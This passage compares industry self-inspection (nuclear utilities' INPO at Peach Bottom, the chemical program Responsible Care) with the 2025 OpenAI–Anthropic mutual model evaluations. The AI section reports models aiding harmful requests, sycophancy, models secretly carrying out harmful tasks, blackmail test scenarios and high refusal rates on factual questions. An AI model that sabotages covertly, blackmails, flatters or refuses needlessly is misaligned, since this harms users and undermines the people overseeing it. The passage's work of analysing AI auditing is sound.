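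This publicity is only one possible reason for the repairs. Factories also faced deadlines, the loss of several customers, and buyers with a legal duty to help make repairs affordable, and Rana Plaza had made owners, workers and governments more worried about unsafe buildings. Publication may still have contributed, for example by letting unions and journalists check whether factories were meeting their deadlines. In the arbitration cases, public progress reports could have helped show which repairs were late, even though the brands' names stayed secret.

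The program could have tested whether publication speeds up repairs by delaying the public release of a random half of its reports while enforcing the same repair deadlines for every factory. Managers, worker representatives and brands would still have received every report within two weeks, so the people in danger would have known about the hazards. If factories whose reports were published without delay had made repairs faster, publicity would have been the likely cause.

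## Industries that inspect themselves: nuclear power, chemicals and an AI exchange

The clothing brands in Bangladesh paid for an inspector that none of them controlled. In other industries, competitors have examined one another or set up their own examiner. American nuclear utilities did so after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, chemical companies started a self-assessment program after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Competitors understand the technology better than most outsiders, but a company may want to embarrass a rival, or to protect it in the hope of similar treatment.

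| | Nuclear utilities, 1980s | Chemical companies, 1990s | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the examining | An industry institute, with staff from other utilities | Each company examined itself | Each company tested the other's models |
| Who saw the results | The utility, other chief executives and an insurer | The trade association | Everyone |
| What could follow a bad result | Pressure from peers, the insurer and a regulator that could close plants | Expulsion, which the association never used | Bad publicity |

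### Nuclear power's private inspectors

The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the industry's fear that another serious accident anywhere could ruin every nuclear operator. Even a utility with an excellent record therefore had a strong reason to care how other utilities ran their reactors.

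INPO staff inspected each plant together with "peer evaluators" from other utilities. They watched operators and maintenance crews at work, then presented their findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO also rated each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It kept the ratings from the public, but Rees describes meetings at which INPO's president showed them, utility by utility, to the industry's chief executives. This shamed executives with poor ratings in front of a very small group of peers whose opinion they valued and whose expertise they could hardly question.

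Poor ratings could also matter financially. The plants' insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covered Philadelphia Electric on the condition that INPO send it every evaluation of the company's reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to close, stood behind INPO. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), repeat Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." They add that regulation had reduced competition between utilities, which probably made it easier to let a competitor's staff into the control room.

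### Warnings at Peach Bottom

The dispute over Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) dealt with a company that resisted. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described it in a confidential letter to a member of the utility's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), an executive at the utility, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with several of INPO's earlier reports.

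In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining, and they told the utility's two most senior executives. They returned after a year, sooner than normal, and put the plant in category 5. Managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986, Pate met the two executives privately after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. An inspection that October found some improvement, and the plant rose to category 4.

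On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after six General Electric engineers, not INPO, reported that operators were sleeping on shift. The utility had assigned the engineers to the operators' shifts in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers first complained to the utility's managers, without success, and then went to the NRC. Staff later described rubber-band fights and video games in the control room, and one person said that everyone in it had once been asleep.

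INPO had correctly identified poor supervision, but periodic inspections apparently did not reveal how badly the operators were behaving. The engineers could see it because they worked beside the operators on every shift, much as embedded evaluators work inside an AI developer. The engineers also had somewhere to take their complaint when managers did nothing.

After the shutdown, INPO put more pressure on the company's leadership. In August 1987, Pate told a committee of the board that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but that its improvements were unlikely to last, because the company's approach to running its reactors had not changed. The company still told the NRC at a public meeting in September that the problems were mainly at the plant. INPO then returned the plant to category 5. At an exit meeting in October, according to Pate, the chief executive asked why INPO was telling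 him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

Pate's January letter was much harsher. He called the situation an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and pointed out that the company had removed operators and plant managers but apparently held nobody at headquarters accountable. He also supplied copies for every board member and asked the utility to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials, all readers with power over the company that the general public lacked.

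Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted that senior management was fully responsible. In April 1988, the utility submitted a more comprehensive plan that included a reorganization and new managers. It did so only after what the NRC, in an assessment of the plant, called "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations." Joseph Paquette was chairman and chief executive when the utility later reported to the NRC's commissioners. James Everett had held both positions when INPO first put the plant in its lowest category.

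INPO probably contributed to these changes, but the utility already had a strong reason to satisfy the NRC because two of its reactors were closed. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) shows that the regulator had also concluded that corporate management had failed to identify and correct the problem. INPO's own effect is easier to judge from the period before the shutdown, when more than two years of private warnings produced little lasting improvement.

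According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom the shutdown came first, and Pate asked the utility to share his letter more than nine months later. If INPO had shown the NRC its category 5 rating in January 1986 and called for action, the regulator might have acted sooner. But other utilities might then have been less frank with INPO's inspectors.

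### Confidential and public reports

INPO influenced Philadelphia Electric but was not credible to the public, because the public had not seen its reports. People living near Peach Bottom could not have known in early 1986 that the industry's own inspectors had given the plant their lowest rating. Secrecy also made it easier for the utility to tell different audiences different things. It told the NRC in public that headquarters was not the main problem, which it could hardly have done if newspapers had reported that INPO had concluded the opposite.

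Confidentiality allowed INPO to be blunt. Pate called the utility's corporate organization "lethargic and defensive," and INPO's earlier notes included judgments about management that INPO described as subjective. METR, by contrast, left some unflattering claims out of its public report on four AI developers because they were not solidly defensible. In a private report, an auditor can alert a company to a problem before the evidence is strong enough to publish.

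The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, sued the NRC to obtain safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, partly because companies might stop volunteering information if the government could not keep it confidential. That risk is a serious argument for secrecy when disclosure is voluntary, though the argument is weaker if the law can require companies to disclose.

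Pate's letter did become public, and INPO's ties to the industry then made its criticism more persuasive, just as a newspaper's endorsement is more persuasive when it is surprising. Three Mile Island Alert, a local group critical of nuclear power, quotes his verdict in its account of Peach Bottom. INPO kept its bad ratings secret, although publishing them would have done the most to make the public trust it.

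Private and public reporting can also work together. The Bangladesh Accord gave factories and brands its inspection reports a few weeks before publishing them. An AI auditor could give a developer time to fix a dangerous fault before publishing it, with a deadline the developer could not extend alone. Peach Bottom suggests the deadline matters, because executives who disagreed with INPO could put off serious changes for years.

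### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also feared that one company's accident would damage all the others. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed most people did not distinguish between companies. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

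In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose how much and by what means. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had expelled no one for this.

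King and Lenox tested whether companies in Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that plants had to report to the US government from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and measured how far each facility's actual emissions were above or below that amount. A firm's score was the average for its facilities, with larger ones counting for more.

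When Responsible Care began, firms were more likely to be members if they had higher emissions than expected or operated in dirtier parts of the industry. Members then improved their relative performance more slowly than nonmembers, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. That method relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed them down.

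King and Lenox attribute the result to the lack of sanctions. A company with high emissions could join and gain respectability while doing little more than it had already planned. The program could even act as a "smoke screen," since companies that might otherwise have responded to public pressure in visibly different ways all claimed to follow the same codes. Cleaner companies would pay for better practices while sharing the reputation of members that had not improved.

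Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers, which would make them look dirtier. The program may also have helped the industry in ways that a comparison of members with nonmembers would miss. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, and nonmembers improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

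A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. It predicted a firm's membership partly from conditions at its other plants. For example, a company might join because its New Jersey plant is under strong local pressure to reduce pollution. That pressure should not directly change emissions at its Louisiana plant, so any change there is more likely to be an effect of the program.

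In a working version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average reduction in pollution per employee from Responsible Care. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7% to 9%, about as much as the industry normally cuts in a year. The method assumes that companies don't transfer what they learn at one plant to another, though they sometimes do. Still, the study reached much the same conclusion as King and Lenox with a different method.

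### Outside certification

The industry was already changing Responsible Care. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered Lenox's criticism by saying that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security program included third-party verification. From 2005, members had to have outsiders certify their compliance.

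Certification does not seem to have made much difference. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado compared members with similar nonmembers before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

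These results don't prove that certification was useless, because serious accidents are rare and even a worthwhile reduction might be too small to detect. If certification did have little effect, a plausible reason is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing pollution without establishing that pollution has fallen. King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation might need "informed outsiders" who could also impose sanctions, and a certifier who only checks procedures does not fully meet that description. In Gujarat, more accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants most at risk of penalties from the regulator.

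AI developers' safety frameworks resemble the early Responsible Care codes in that each company largely sets its own targets. Certifying that a developer follows an undemanding framework could therefore give the public little protection. A certifier would be more useful if it also tested the developer's models or recorded how often safeguards failed.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

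In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. To avoid misunderstandings, they exchanged results before publishing separate reports on August 27. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the findings are now useful mainly as evidence of how rivals behave as auditors.

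*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exchange. Anthropic compared four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In its largest test, a version of Claude played the user in thousands of invented situations, and another copy of Claude scored the replies, usually without being told which model had written them.

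Anthropic found that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned, or severely at odds with its developer's intentions. It judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack or making drugs. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too readily.

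OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models and presented the results beside those of the same four OpenAI models. The Claude models were generally good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and slightly outperformed o3 in one such test. They scored lower than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They refused up to 70% of the time on factual questions they had to answer without looking anything up, which kept false answers low but made the models less useful. In 13 scenarios that tempted models to deceive or break rules, OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

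Both companies warned against precise comparisons, with good reason. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and the software gave OpenAI's models instructions about tools in an unfamiliar format. Partly as a result, GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In one set of tests, the Claude models were much more successful at secretly carrying out harmful tasks, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its software, which discarded models' hidden reasoning between steps.

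A company's own tests can also favor its rival. OpenAI designed many of its tests around known weaknesses in its own models, so a Claude model might pass them easily and still have other weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI had thought to look for. Likewise, Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around known problems with Claude. A fairer comparison would need tests that neither company built around its own models, or a large enough mixture of both companies' tests.

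### A rival's reasons to be harsh or lenient

A developer can win customers by showing that a rival's model is unsafe, so readers have reason to distrust a developer's criticism of its rivals. But both reports contain findings that helped the other company. Anthropic praised o3 and reported that its own models were better at sabotage. OpenAI reported that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions better than o3 did.

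OpenAI also corrected an error that had made Anthropic's models look worse, which a company trying only to embarrass its rival could have left in place. Its automated grader had marked the Claude models down for some safe answers. For example, when a user asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants, Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria that apply equally to everyone, and the grader counted this as a failure. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that such mistakes caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models in that test.

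Going easy on a rival is harder for readers to detect. Suppose that publishing a damaging finding earns a developer $2 million in new business and costs its rival $5 million. In a single exchange, each developer gains $2 million by publishing, whatever the other does, but if both publish, each ends up losing $3 million. Now suppose that they may repeat the exchange, and one damaging report would lead both to publish everything from then on. A developer that publishes first gains $2 million once but loses $3 million in each later round. If the chance of another round is always above 40%, both do better by withholding damaging findings. Regular exchanges could therefore produce gentler reports than a single one.

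There is no evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic made such a bargain. Anthropic published serious criticism of GPT-4.1, including a finding that the model had explained how to weaponize anthrax. But the criticism may have harmed OpenAI little, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the reports appeared and could say that the new model was better. Anthropic could similarly point to improvements in Claude Opus 4.1. Criticism of a model that a company was about to release would be a harder test of whether rivals are willing to hurt each other.

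Public access to the models also made it risky to hide a fault, since outsiders could test the same models and publish what they found. Anthropic made this easier by releasing some of its testing materials. Outsiders could not run such checks on unreleased models or internal safeguards, and developers would be reluctant to show these to a competitor. Mutual testing is therefore poorly suited to the risks that METR studied inside the four companies.

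Some readers drew comparisons despite the warnings. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that o3 had behaved most robustly and that three other OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse. This fairly summarizes Anthropic's main results, but o3 did no better than the Claude models in another of Anthropic's tests. No one appears to have measured whether the exchange changed readers' opinions of either company.

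It is also hard to say whether the exchange made any model safer, because neither company's report identifies a model change that resulted from the other's findings. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's criticisms generally matched work OpenAI was already doing. Anthropic said the exercise gave it new evidence about its models and helped it improve its tests.

### Whether the exchange has continued

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a second exchange, and there is no sign that Google, Meta or xAI has joined a similar one. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they require a lot of organizing and experience with unfamiliar models. They thought releasing tests for anyone to use would be easier to expand. OpenAI was more enthusiastic about developers holding one another accountable, but also thought government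 institutes could help by standardizing the tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers founded in 2023, would be an obvious organizer of an AI exchange. Its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the Forum does not appear to have published results from members testing one another's models. It has no inspectors or ratings like INPO's. No American regulator has power over AI developers comparable to the NRC's power to close a reactor.

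A larger exchange could reduce some of the problems with the 2025 pilot. If five developers each supplied tests and an outside body ran all of them on every company's models, no developer could soften its findings about a particular rival. The outside body could also check for tests that work badly with unfamiliar models. Developers might still agree to supply only easy tests, so the outside body would need to add some of its own and keep them secret until testing was finished.
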